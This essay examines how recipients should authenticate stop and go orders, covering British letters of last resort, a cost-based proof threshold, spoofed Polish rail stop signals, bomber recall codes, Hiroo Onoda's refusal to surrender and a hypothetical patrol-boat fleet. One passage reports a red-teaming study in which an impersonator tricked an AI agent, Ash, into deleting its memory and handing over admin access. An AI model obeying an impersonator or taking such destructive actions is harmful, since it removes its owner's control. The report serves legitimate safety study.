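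Liz Truss was prime minister for 50 days in 2022. The chance that a new submarine took over the patrol during that time was about 50 in 130, or 38 percent, so her letter probably never went on patrol. In that case, a crew that sailed under her predecessor, Boris Johnson, was still carrying his letter when her successor, Rishi Sunak, took office.

The 1980s brief seems to contradict McKeon's account. In it, officials told the incoming prime minister that Margaret Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative" and asked for a decision on new ones. Read literally, this would leave a submarine at sea with no valid last-resort order, only a lapsed letter in its safe. The officials may have meant only that the new prime minister had to replace her letters. McKeon's version seems more likely to describe what happens in practice, because it fits what Hennessy said about Blair. But the government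 has not publicly confirmed either version, and a captain would need to know which was right before he opened the envelope.

A new prime minister could in theory cancel the old letter by radio, but no public source appears to describe this happening. Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015) records a question asking David Cameron for the date on which he sent a message superseding the one from his predecessor, Gordon Brown. The answer was that new prime ministers do write to the commanders, but that the process would not be discussed further. The Ministry of Defence's *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister* (2019) responds to a later question about how the letters reach a submarine that is already at sea. Officials said they held relevant information but would not release it, because it would interest potential adversaries. There may well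 be a procedure for this case, perhaps by signal, but the reply doesn't describe it.

Gower explains that the government can send a submarine new targets or change its readiness during a patrol, so it could presumably also send an order to disregard the letter in the safe. But the crew would not acknowledge the message, because transmitting could give away their position, so the prime minister would not know whether it had arrived. If crews accepted such messages, an enemy could also try to prevent retaliation by forging one.

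A courier could presumably board a submarine by helicopter during a patrol to swap the letters. Il Post reports that Cameron once had a helicopter lower him onto one of these submarines to see the safe that held his letter. But the submarine would have to surface, and the purpose of the patrol is to stay hidden, so Naval Gazing overstates only slightly when it calls a swap during a patrol obviously impossible.

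### If the prime minister dies in office

A letter of last resort has to remain valid after its writer dies, because that is when the captain is meant to read it. If a prime minister died of a heart attack in peacetime, the letters would presumably stay in all four safes until a successor wrote new ones. The government would still be working, so no captain would have grounds to open one.

It is less clear who could give a live order in the meantime. Gower says that during a crisis, a prime minister may nominate "nuclear deputies", who can decide whether to use nuclear weapons if the prime minister dies. Under the 1980s plan, the first deputy would go to Whitehall and the second to the navy's headquarters at Northwood, outside London, but the prime minister was to appoint them formally only as tension rose. If a prime minister died suddenly outside a crisis, there might be no deputy in place,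 and public sources do not explain who could order a launch before the king appointed a successor. They also do not explain whether a deputy's appointment ends when the prime minister who made it leaves office.

A deputy who survives an attack takes precedence over the letter, since the captain should open it only if both the prime minister and the deputy are dead. But if the deputy decides not to retaliate and dies before telling the submarine, the captain could hear nothing, complete his checks and open a letter that orders him to fire. To prevent this, the deputy would have to send a stop order while the transmitters still worked.

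### What the paper letter achieves and what it costs

Because the letter is replaced by hand, nobody has to transmit a code, and no enemy can forge the replacement by radio. A forger would have to get an envelope into a guarded safe. The successor also needs nothing from the predecessor. The old minister in the example fleet can block a successor by withholding a password, but Starmer could not have stopped Burnham from writing new letters that way. Staff at the base have to know whose courier to admit, but they can follow the news and phone London.

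Each submarine sails with everything its crew needs to launch, so a crew could do so even if its letter said not to. Gower notes that British submarines have no permissive action links, which are locks that stop a weapon from working until the crew enters a code from higher command. Arms Control Wonk reports that senior naval figures have suggested a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate. Naval Gazing argues that a rogue launch is very unlikely, since several officers would have to cooperate and the rest of the crew would probably intervene. That seems right, but it means the arrangement depends far more on the crew's discipline than on the letter.

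The most obvious drawback is the delay at sea. Another is that nobody can check the letter's contents. If a courier swapped the envelopes, the captain would have no reason to suspect it, and by the time he read the letter there would be no one left to ask. He might recognise the prime minister's handwriting, but that is a weak check. It would be just as hard to catch an honest mistake by the prime minister, such as an ambiguous sentence or an order to retaliate that didn't make clear how the captain should work out who had attacked.

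The example fleet could copy part of this. Whenever a boat is in port, technicians could load the current minister's instructions for a long loss of contact, and no radio message could change them. The three boats out of contact on day 12 would then keep the old minister's instructions until they came home. This would do little harm if the old minister had told them to stop and wait, but a lot if they had been told to keep intercepting vessels. The boats also have no crew to notice when an instruction no longer makes sense.

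### Should the contents stay secret?

The main argument for secrecy is deterrence. As Gower puts it, an adversary cannot rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, whatever the letter contains. Secrecy also leaves prime ministers free to write what they believe. One who thinks it would be pointless to kill millions of people after Britain has been destroyed can order the captain to hold fire without Moscow knowing. If the letters were public, every prime minister would be under pressure to promise retaliation.

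However, nobody can hold a prime minister to account for an order that nobody else has read. In Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Submarines* (2020), a defence minister told MPs that legal advice contributes to any decision to fire. A prime minister writing alone could get only general legal advice, since a lawyer cannot assess an attack that has not happened. By most accounts, nobody reviews the finished letter.

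Secrecy is easier to justify for the current letter than for old ones. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary, with no obvious damage to deterrence. Forces News claims that Major, Blair and Brown told the BBC they had ruled out attacks on civilian targets, but Naval Gazing found that only Callaghan had given any hint of his instructions, so the claim may be wrong. If several former prime ministers did say they had ordered restraint, an enemy might reasonably guess that the current one had too. That is a fair argument for keeping old letters closed for decades, but it doesn't require destroying them.

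A new prime minister can replace the old letter without knowing what it said, because the new letter replaces the whole order rather than amending it. A new prime minister can also ask for advice despite the secrecy, as Cameron did when he consulted Major about how he had approached the task. But the secrecy does matter while the old letter is still at sea. Blair could not tell whether he would have found Major's orders intolerable, so he could not judge whether it was worth bringing the submarine home early to replace the letter.

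## Setting the standard of proof for stop orders and go orders

How much proof a receiver should demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A British submarine captain may spend hours or days on checks before he opens the prime minister's letter. A Polish train that picks up the railway's emergency stop signal brakes at once, and staff investigate afterwards. Both practices are sensible, because a captain who wrongly decides that his government is dead may fire nuclear missiles, whereas a false alarm on the railway usually delays trains by a few minutes.

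### The cost rule

Let F be the cost of obeying a forged order and R the cost of refusing a genuine one. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, given everything the receiver knows. ("Genuine" here includes lawful, so a usurper's order counts as forged even if he has the right code.) Obeying does harm only if the order is forged, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of refusing is p × R. Obeying is better when

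(1 − p) × F < p × R

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + R)

Suppose a patrol boat receives an order to pause in peacetime. Obeying a forged order would do 1 unit of harm (F = 1), because the coast would go unwatched for a while. Ignoring a genuine one would do 9 (R = 9), because the boat might seize or sink a ship it should have left alone. The boat should therefore obey if the order has more than a 10 percent chance of being genuine, even if it is probably a forgery. If F were 9 and R were 1, the boat should obey only above 90 percent. Only the ratio of F to R matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either harm.

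War usually raises F for a stop order, since an idle fleet greatly helps an invader. It can also raise R, as when the order calls off an attack after a ceasefire. When a stop can be undone, F is roughly the harm done by each idle hour multiplied by the hours until somebody notices the forgery and restarts the boats. If a boat hears the order to resume at its next listening time, 12 hours later, F might be 1. If jamming blocks that order for nine listening times, F is 9, and with R still at 9 the threshold rises from 10 percent to 50 percent.

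The rule also shows how strong a code needs to be. Suppose genuine orders always pass the check, forged ones pass with probability q, and N forged orders arrive for every genuine one. An order that has passed is then genuine with probability 1 / (1 + Nq), and the receiver should obey it if

q < R / (F × N)

With a thousand forgeries for each genuine order, the 10 percent standard requires q to be below about 1 in 111, which takes a 7-bit code. The 90 percent standard requires q to be below about 1 in 9,000, which takes 14 bits. The difference is only seven bits, and MAVLink's 48-bit tag is more than long enough for both. Shortening the code therefore does almost nothing to make a fleet easier to stop. Giving stop codes to more people or requiring fewer signatures helps far more.

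A lawful successor may have no code. Suppose forged and genuine orders are equally common, and one genuine order in five comes from someone who has the right to give it but lacks the code. Out of ten orders, five forgeries and one genuine order will fail the check, so an order that fails has a 1 in 6 chance of being genuine. That is above the 10 percent threshold for a boat with F = 1 and R = 9, so the boat should apparently obey the order.

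But an enemy who learned that the boats obey such orders would send many more of them. With 20 forgeries for each genuine order, the chance that a failed order is genuine drops to about 1 percent. So p depends partly on the rule the receivers follow, and a designer should calculate it assuming the enemy knows that rule.

### Stops that anyone can give

Some systems require no proof. Anybody may press the red button beside an escalator. Perez treats this as the simplest kind of stop because the danger is visible, no expertise is needed, and stopping is usually safe. People may still fail to press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped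 the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

Poland's railways have a radio version of the button, called radio-stop, which triggers trains' emergency brakes. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), the signal was not encrypted and required no authentication. On the night of 25 August 2023, an unauthorized person sent it in the north-west of the country, delaying more than 20 services. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed over the weekend. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

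Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over some of the signals. Railway staff also reported hearing the Russian national anthem on their radios. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise Poland before an election. A Polish cybersecurity website thought pranksters were more likely, and objected to the word "cyberattack" because nobody had needed to break into anything.

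The consequences were small. The head of PKP PLK, the company that runs the tracks, said in a statement carried in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK* that such signals delayed passenger trains by between tens of seconds and somewhat under twenty minutes, and never endangered anyone. He had an interest in being reassuring, but the other reports don't mention any injuries. He also said that the open signal had prevented many dangerous events. Delays stayed short because, as he explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, the dispatcher and the driver checked immediately after a train stopped whether the signal had come from their area, and if it had not, the train moved on within minutes.

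If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a false stop, a train should brake whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.1 percent. Braking would then be right even if 99 in 100 stop signals were false.

The signal is still worth making harder to fake, because the harm from false stops adds up and in a war an enemy could halt trains just when the army needed them. PKP PLK decided to speed up replacing analogue radios with digital ones, which it expected to cost the industry about 200 million zloty. By January 2025, a digital network able to carry a coded stop signal was in place on about 1,600 kilometres of line, according to Poland's Ministry of Infrastructure (2025). The current project covered about 13,800 kilometres, but the company was in mediation with its contractor and the ministry could give no completion date. Meanwhile, the company had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with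 ones that could use a signal harder to imitate, and it planned to start studying such a signal that year.

With a coded signal, the radio set would authenticate the order, so a railway worker who sees a car on the tracks could stop a train without having to prove anything first. This seems the best arrangement when staff already carry the equipment. But someone without a railway radio could no longer send the signal, even in a real emergency.

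American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car exchanges messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that these messages are weakly authenticated (CVE-2025-1727). According to its *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an attacker could send brake commands that stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure makes F much larger than it was in Poland, because the train could be unable to stop when it needs to.

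CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw, and nobody can do so over the internet. The railroads' trade association is working on new equipment and protocols. One manufacturer, Siemens, says no software fix is planned because the problem lies in the shared protocol. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known for 20 years. Equipment built to last decades can be very slow to fix, so the fleet's designers should not count on adding authentication later.

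### One crew can block a missile launch

Stopping the launch of a US land-based missile is reportedly much easier than launching one, but only authorised crews can order the stop. In 2024, Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Today* that there was no system to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that there were many. Five underground control centres and an airborne one can launch a given missile with proper authorisation, and each can also send an "inhibit launch" order to the missile's silo. Costlow added that Air Force software rules for nuclear systems make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

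The cost rule supports this bias in peacetime. A forged launch order could kill millions of people, while a mistaken inhibit order would keep a missile in its silo when nobody needed to launch it. During an attack, wrongly inhibiting a launch would be far more harmful from a war planner's point of view. Costlow does not explain how long an inhibit order lasts or who can lift it, and a disloyal crew could do much more damage if nobody else could override its order. He is a policy analyst defending these missiles in a public argument, so his letter is better evidence of what the rules require than of how well they work.

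Launch controls were once biased toward letting orders through. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros into the early 1970s. According to The Diplomat, he said the command worried less about unauthorised launches than about locks interfering with a real order. The Air Force denies his account.

### Bombers with no recall code

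In the early 1960s, US bombers could take off on a warning under a procedure called positive control. They flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an authenticated order to attack, so stopping them up to that point required no proof. The procedure still depended on the pilots' discipline. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation at the time, told The Real News Network that he had asked the commander of a small US air base in South Korea what his pilots would do if no further order came. The commander first said he thought they would come back, then said that most of them would.

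Ellsberg said that there was no authenticated way to cancel the order to attack after it went out. Some bombers needed as long as 12 hours to reach their targets, and crews had instructions to ignore any unauthenticated order to stand down. The official reason, he reported, was that the Soviets might discover a stop code and use it to send the whole force home.

This fear was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had little to gain by forging an order to bomb itself and a great deal to gain by forging a recall. A stop order therefore deserved more suspicion than a go order. The main danger was theft, since a single spy could have turned back every bomber that used the stolen code. The Air Force could have reduced that danger by giving each group of bombers a different code. Guessing was easier to prevent, because ten more bits in a code are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in forgeries.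 Having no stop code amounts to demanding certainty, which the cost rule supports only if refusing a genuine recall does no harm. If the Soviet Union had surrendered after the bombers set out, refusing a recall would have killed millions of people.

Ellsberg also told The Real News Network that Air Force officers had privately given him another reason. They feared the president might lose his nerve, or accept a Soviet surrender, while the bombers were on their way. If Ellsberg was right, the officers wanted to block lawful recalls as well as forged ones.

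The evidence for his account is mixed. *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film about a bomber attack that nobody can call back, uses the same detail and explanation. Ellsberg took this as support because Peter George, who wrote the novel behind the film, had been an officer in British bombers. But George's experience was of British procedures, and as a novelist he could have invented the detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, confirms positive control. It also warns that there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly once the order to execute it had gone out. That shows how rigid the plan was, but reworking an attack is harder than cancelling it.

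Blair disagreed with Ellsberg, telling The Diplomat that sealed codes for ending an attack existed for much of the 1960s and later, and that commanders could recall bombers that had passed their turning-back point. He had checked these codes himself at crew changeovers, to guard against tampering. However, Blair served on missile crews in the early 1970s, so his checks can't show what bombers carried in 1961. He accepted that Ellsberg might have been right about the late 1950s. Declassified papers have not settled the matter, since the released copy of the emergency procedures by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) omits the chapter on nuclear execution messages.

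The two accounts are consistent if the Air Force introduced a recall code sometime in the 1960s. That seems the most likely explanation, but it is a guess, and what happened in the early 1960s is still disputed.

### Is stopping always the safe side?

Engineers often design machines to stop when in doubt, as an escalator should. That design is wrong for a machine defending against an enemy who wants it to stop.

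Stopping can also do physical harm. Perez notes that an escalator that halts without warning can injure riders, and that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the leak the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut a plant down in a set sequence. Under the EU's AI Act, the stop button must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", but the act does not define that state. Cutting a patrol boat's engine in a storm or a shipping lane could be more dangerous than letting it sail on.

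The word "stop" can also cover orders with very different consequences, as an experiment with AI agents showed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents for two weeks on isolated virtual machines, with email, long-term memory and accounts on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash.

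Ash again refused the researcher's requests in the original channel, because the account's permanent ID number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted its stored files, including its memory and its records of dealings with people, and accepted new instructions that changed its name and handed over administrative access.

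It is less clear whether Ash actually shut down. A summary in the paper says that it complied with a shutdown request, but a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing to shut down. Shapira and colleagues describe the work as exploratory, and it does not show how often an agent would be fooled. Ash ran on one model, Kimi K2.5, and the researchers had not restricted the tools their agents could use. Still, a single case shows that the failure can happen.

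The requests needed different amounts of proof. The owner could probably have undone a shutdown in minutes, so a fairly low standard would have been reasonable. Deleting the files was much harder to undo. Handing over administrative access was a go order, since it let a stranger give Ash any further order. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID number in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. That would help on Discord, but not on services that lack a stable identifier.

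In another of their tests, Ash had published a researcher's name without permission, and the researcher used guilt to press it into larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. The owner reversed this with a single message telling Ash that the server was its own. A better identity check would not have helped, because the researcher did not need to impersonate anyone and Ash had no rule about who could tell it to leave.

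### Separate standards for the example fleet

The patrol boats need separate standards for four orders:

- **Pause:** break off interceptions, keep the engine running and stay clear of other ships.
- **Recall:** return to port.
- **Disable:** shut down the engine and weapons until technicians repair the boat.
- **Resume:** go back to intercepting vessels.

The values of F and R below are invented, like the fleet, and a real navy would argue over all of them. Each pair lists F first, then R.

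| Order | Costs in peace | Obey above | Costs in war | Obey above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1, 9 | 10% | 9, 9 | 50% |
| Recall | 3, 9 | 25% | 27, 9 | 75% |
| Disable | 27, 3 | 90% | 57, 3 | 95% |
| Resume | 99, 1 | 99% | 99, 11 | 90% |

A false recall does more harm than a false pause because a boat may need days to return to its station. Refusing a genuine order to disable usually does little harm, since a pause will already have ended most of the danger. The exception is a boat that the enemy is boarding. Resume is the only order that requires less proof in war, because leaving the coast unguarded then does more harm.

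A boat's computer cannot estimate that an order is 25 percent likely to be genuine. The designers have to turn each percentage into a requirement the computer can check:

1. **To pause,** a boat needs only the signatures that the list of authorised people already calls for. Each person on the list has a separate key for pausing, which can do nothing else, so a thief who steals one cannot sink or redirect anything. The switch on the hull needs no signature.
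2. **To recall,** the duty commander must also sign, after confirming the order with the person who gave it. The boats pause while they wait for this second signature.
3. **To disable,** both the minister and the duty commander must sign, and the boat must already be paused. If the enemy is boarding a boat, the duty commander's signature is enough for that boat.
4. **To resume,** the minister must sign and name the stop order being lifted. The duty commander countersigns after speaking to the minister in person.

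In war, a pause of the whole fleet also needs the duty commander's signature.

These standards limit the damage if someone has kept a copy of the old minister's keys after day 12. That person could still pause the boats, which would be a nuisance, but could not restart them without the agreement of a duty commander, who knows that the minister has changed. But one stubborn or frightened commander can also keep the fleet idle. That is probably tolerable in peacetime, but in a war the government would need to be able to replace the commander quickly.

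The boats also have to be told whether the country is at war. An enemy planning a surprise attack would send forged or stolen pause orders just before launching it, while the boats were still applying the peacetime standard. The minister should therefore be able to switch the boats to the wartime standard as soon as tension rises. But the switch makes them harder to stop, so a usurper would want to use it too. The boats should treat it as a go order and require the same proof as for an order to resume.

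## Making a countermand believable to Hiroo Onoda and other holdouts

A soldier who suspects a trick can demand more proof with each stop order, whereas a patrol boat's computer applies the same test every time. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, rejected leaflets, letters, newspapers and his own family's appeals for 28 years after Japan surrendered in 1945. *Onoda of the Jungle* (Langbart, 2023), from the US National Archives, recounts that Onoda gave up in March 1974, when his former commander came to the island and officially relieved him of duty.

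This account of Onoda's reasons comes mainly from his memoir, *No surrender* (1974), and from summaries of it such as *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda* on h2g2, a reader-written online guide. He produced the memoir with a ghostwriter within months of coming home. He had good reason to make his choices look logical, and the ghostwriter later doubted him, so the reasons below are what he claimed afterwards.

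### The promise he was given

Onoda went to Lubang in December 1944, aged 22, to wreck its airstrip and pier before the Americans landed. He had trained at a branch of the Nakano School, which taught guerrilla warfare, propaganda and covert operations. His orders forbade him to surrender or to kill himself. A superior told him that "whatever happens, we'll come back for you", though it might take three years or five.

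Accounts differ on who promised Onoda that his own side would come for him. According to h2g2, it was the division commander. Barnett, writing for the Warfare History Network, names General Akira Muto, chief of staff of the army in the Philippines. Irvine (2023), in *Hiroo Onoda*, names Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given Onoda his assignment. None of these accounts mentions a password or other sign by which Onoda could recognise a genuine recall. He had only that promise to go by, and a leaflet telling him to walk down to the enemy did not fit it.

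### Leaflets, letters and loudspeakers

American troops took Lubang in early 1945, and Onoda went into the hills with three other soldiers, Yuichi Akatsu, Shoichi Shimada and Kinshichi Kozuka. In October another group of Japanese soldiers showed them a note that islanders had left. It said the war had ended on 15 August and they should come down. They could check it only against their own experience, and someone had fired on them, which they thought would not have happened if the war had ended. The note would have been more believable if the patrols had first held their fire for a few weeks.

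Near the end of 1945, aircraft dropped a printed surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the army in the Philippines. He was the right person to send it, but Onoda and his three companions could check only the wording. Onoda objected that the leaflet cited a "Direct Imperial Order", a term he had never heard, and Irvine reports that he also thought it was full of errors. A Japanese staff officer could have checked the text for mistakes, but a genuine surrender order was bound to look odd to soldiers whose training had never allowed for one. Yamashita was also an American prisoner by then, so even an authentic signature would not have shown that he had signed freely.

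The leaflets may have convinced other soldiers. Trefalt (2003), in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975*, reports that about 40 others on Lubang surrendered in March 1946. They recalled surrendering because they had realised the war was over, whereas Onoda wrote that they were hungry.

Akatsu left the group in 1949 and surrendered the following year. According to h2g2, he came back with a search party and loudspeakers. The others knew him, but they considered him a deserter, and the appeals sounded to them like clumsy translations. They also found a Japanese newspaper with an article about themselves, which Onoda decided was "poisoned candy". The searchers would have done better to use what Akatsu knew about the group's habits and have somebody else speak.

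In February 1952, aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the men's families. The men could recognise the faces, but decided that the letters were another trick. Even if they had believed them, their families had no authority to cancel a military order. Taniguchi, the officer who had given Onoda his orders, was alive in Japan, and the drop could have included a written order from him that mentioned a detail of their last meeting.

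A Philippine army unit shot Shimada dead in May 1954. Onoda's brother Toshio searched the island with a loudspeaker that year and in 1959. Onoda later wrote that by 1959 he and Kozuka had so many fixed ideas that they could not understand anything that did not fit them. After the 1959 search, the Japanese government declared that the two men must have died in 1954. Trefalt writes that after Kozuka's death in 1972, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* accused the government of deliberately ignoring press reports in 1960 and 1962 that blamed Japanese soldiers for murder and assault on Lubang.

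### The radio and the search of 1972

In 1965 the two men stole a transistor radio, on which they sometimes picked up programmes in Japanese. These should have been the best evidence they ever had that the war was over, because nobody was broadcasting them to persuade the two men of anything. But Onoda believed that Japan would fight until every citizen was dead, so he concluded that a country still making radio programmes could not have lost.

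On 19 October 1972, police shot Kozuka dead while he and Onoda were raiding farmers' supplies and burning their rice. A six-month search followed. Trefalt describes an advertising balloon, leaflets dropped from helicopters, and appeals from Onoda's brother and sister. His father, aged 83, also came. Onoda was sure that his siblings' voices were real, but thought that Japanese intelligence was using the search as cover to gather information before an invasion. He also read newspaper reports of Kozuka's death. The reports didn't mention a good-luck belt that Kozuka had worn, so Onoda concluded that the Americans had doctored them.

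Taniguchi joined this search too. Onoda had read that Taniguchi was now a bookseller but thought this was a cover story, reasoning that a major who had really retired would have sent him new orders. So the authorities had the right man on the island, but the search still failed. Taniguchi could have left written orders along Onoda's usual routes, naming a meeting place with no police nearby. Onoda's father angrily pointed out that his son was unlikely to come out now that Kozuka's death had shown he would be shot.

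### Suzuki and Taniguchi

Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old traveller, pitched his tent on Lubang on 15 February 1974. Five days later Onoda walked up to him with a rifle. Suzuki was alone and spoke natural Japanese. He was wearing socks with his sandals, which Onoda thought no islander would do, since anyone who could afford socks would have shoes. In a passage quoted by HistoryNet, a military history site, Onoda wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if not for the socks. Onoda would not eat Suzuki's tinned food until Suzuki had eaten some.

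According to h2g2, Onoda disbelieved 99 percent of what Suzuki told him about the war, but he said an order from Taniguchi in person would convince him. Earlier searchers had been guessing what proof he would accept. Suzuki also took photographs to prove to people in Tokyo that he had really met Onoda.

On 4 March, Taniguchi and Suzuki camped where Suzuki had met Onoda. Onoda approached at dusk on 9 March, camouflaged with sticks and leaves, when it was light enough to recognise a face but dark enough to escape. Taniguchi put on an army uniform and read out an order stating that, by imperial command, the army in the Philippines had ceased combat. A numbered headquarters order relieved Onoda's special squadron of its duties and required its members to report to the nearest superior officer or, failing that, to American or Philippine forces. Onoda could check Taniguchi's face and voice and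 the form of the order, which also included instructions for what to do next. Even so, h2g2 reports that he at first believed Taniguchi could not speak freely in front of Suzuki and that his real orders would come later. A few minutes alone with Taniguchi might have prevented this.

Taniguchi had no authority to give the order, because the Imperial Army had been dissolved for decades and he was now a bookseller. The Japanese government had the authority, but it needed Taniguchi to deliver the order because Onoda would accept it only from him in person. Onoda might well have obeyed him even if the order had been to attack the police station.

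### The islanders, and doubts about the memoir

Trefalt reports that the soldiers murdered more than 30 people on Lubang after 1945. Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015) gives 30 killed and 100 wounded. Emelio Viaña, a farmer, was attacked while having lunch with his two teenage sons on 8 March 1961, and bled to death as they tried to row him to safety. HistoryNet interviewed his great-niece, the filmmaker Mia Stewart, who has collected at least six death certificates based on police reports. Irvine writes that the soldiers mistook islanders for enemy troops, but this is hard to believe of islanders who were eating, sleeping or harvesting rice when they were attacked.

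Islanders called the soldiers "devils of the mountains". Stewart said that on the day Onoda surrendered, local officials had to hold back people who wanted to kill him. President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned him, and there was no investigation. When Onoda visited in 1996, the town council of Looc asked him to compensate seven families. Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) includes a milder account from a local guide, who said the soldiers had not been atrocious when they plundered.

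Onoda's memoir leaves out the killings of civilians. Its ghostwriter, Shin Tsuda, later wrote a book against it. He says Onoda's explanation of what he knew about the defeat was "full of contradictions". The remark is in an extract published in Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, a fundraising page for a translation. Tsuda's son claims Onoda told him he had known the war was over. According to The Buzz's *Onoda, The Man Who Refused To Surrender*, Trefalt has suggested that Onoda may have found it easier to convince himself that he did not know it was over.

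Onoda had a motive to claim ignorance, because if he knew the war was over, he could not pass off the later killings as acts of war. He may therefore have invented some of his reasons for rejecting messages. He did come out when he got the order he had asked for, which counts slightly in his favour. But by then he had been alone for 16 months, and may have just wanted an honourable way to stop.

### Why more messages did not help

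Suppose that Onoda's account is roughly true, and that he began by giving the war a 1 percent chance of being over. If it was over, leaflets were certain to come. If it was not, he thought there was a 90 percent chance that the enemy would drop leaflets anyway. Each leaflet then multiplies the odds that the war is over by 1/0.9, and after ten of them the odds are

(1/99) × (1/0.9)^10 ≈ 0.029

which is a probability of about 2.8 percent. Even this is generous, because it treats each leaflet as new evidence. Someone who believes that the enemy is running a leaflet campaign learns almost nothing from the tenth leaflet. By contrast, a single message that the enemy had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 91 percent.

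Training a soldier to expect deception therefore makes him less likely to believe any later message from his own side, even a true one. The training is still sensible because the Allies did use leaflets as a weapon. Psywarrior's *The United States PSYOP Organization* describes an Australian-run propaganda office with more than 500 staff, whose leaflets aimed to demoralize Japanese troops. But an army that teaches its soldiers to distrust leaflets also needs to give them something else they can rely on.

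### If Taniguchi had been dead

Onoda's return depended on Taniguchi happening to survive for 29 years. Of the four officers Onoda might plausibly have obeyed, only Taniguchi was still alive by 1974. Yamashita had been hanged in 1946 and Muto in 1948, and the division commander had also died.

If Taniguchi had died, his successor in a working army could have cancelled the order, but the Imperial Army had no successors. The government might have sent another officer from the special squadron or one of Onoda's Nakano instructors. Members of the public suggested playing a recording of the emperor saying "The war is over" across the island, but Onoda could easily have dismissed it as a fake. He might also have refused to believe that Taniguchi was dead, as he had refused to believe the newspapers about Kozuka. Most likely he would have stayed in the hills until the police shot him or he grew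 too weak to steal food.

### Other holdouts and other messengers

Some holdouts would not have come out even for a perfect countermand. Irvine writes that Shoichi Yokoi, who hid on Guam until 1972, had known for 20 years that the war was over but was too frightened to surrender. Trefalt finds that fear, shame and disbelief, sometimes all three at once, kept such men in hiding. Some expected the enemy to kill them, and others expected their own army to try them for desertion.

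Men like these needed a believable promise of safety more than proof of who had sent the order. When Yokoi was found, two former holdouts, Bunzo Minagawa and Masashi Ito, flew to Guam, eager to tell him that nobody would kill him. They were good messengers because they had once feared the same thing and had not been killed. Onoda had also killed people, and Marcos pardoned him only after he surrendered. An earlier offer of a pardon might have helped, though the islanders would have had every right to object.

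In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito backed up the surrender broadcast, which the plotters in Tokyo had tried to stop, by sending three princes to confirm the order in person to the large armies overseas. Prince Takeda went to Manchuria, Prince Asaka to China and Prince Kan'in to the southern headquarters in Saigon. They were army officers as well as members of the imperial family, so an enemy would have struggled to find convincing impostors, and generals could question them. But the princes visited headquarters, which then had to pass the order down, and no headquarters could reach Onoda.

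A stranger with no stake in the war can also be believable. In June 1865, after the main Confederate armies had surrendered, the Confederate raider *Shenandoah* was capturing American whaling ships in the Bering Sea. Newspapers on one ship reported General Robert E. Lee's surrender, but also that the Confederate president had vowed to fight on, so Captain James Waddell continued. On 2 August he met a British ship recently out of San Francisco, whose crew told him that the war was over. Unlike an American whaling captain, the British crew had no obvious reason to lie. Waddell put away his guns and sailed to Liverpool to surrender.

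### Arranging the proof in advance

These cases suggest three steps to take before anyone leaves:

1. Agree on the recall proof, such as a phrase that only the sender and receiver know, and practise using it. The order should also cover defeat and a change of government, so that a recall for either reason does not look like a trick.
2. Give the proof to more than one bearer. If each has a 30 percent chance of being dead or unreachable when needed, one bearer fails 30 percent of the time and three fail together only 2.7 percent of the time, as long as one disaster cannot remove them all. The cost is a greater risk of theft. If each copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking, three copies have nearly a 6 percent chance. By the cost rule, that is often acceptable for a stop order but rarely for a go order.
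3. Name a fact that the receiver can check alone, and decide in advance what it will mean. Onoda had a radio, but nobody had told him which broadcasts would show that the war was over, so he made them fit what he already believed.

For the example fleet, the first two steps are mostly in place. The boats sail with the means to check stop orders, and several offices can send those orders. But if a boat's radio has failed, a ship may have to deliver the order using the switch on the hull. The boat is under orders to intercept vessels, so it might attack the ship, much as Onoda might have shot Suzuki. Each boat therefore needs its own short-range signal, set before departure, that makes it hold fire and let a ship come alongside. Someone who stole the signal could reach and stop that one boat but could not redirect it.

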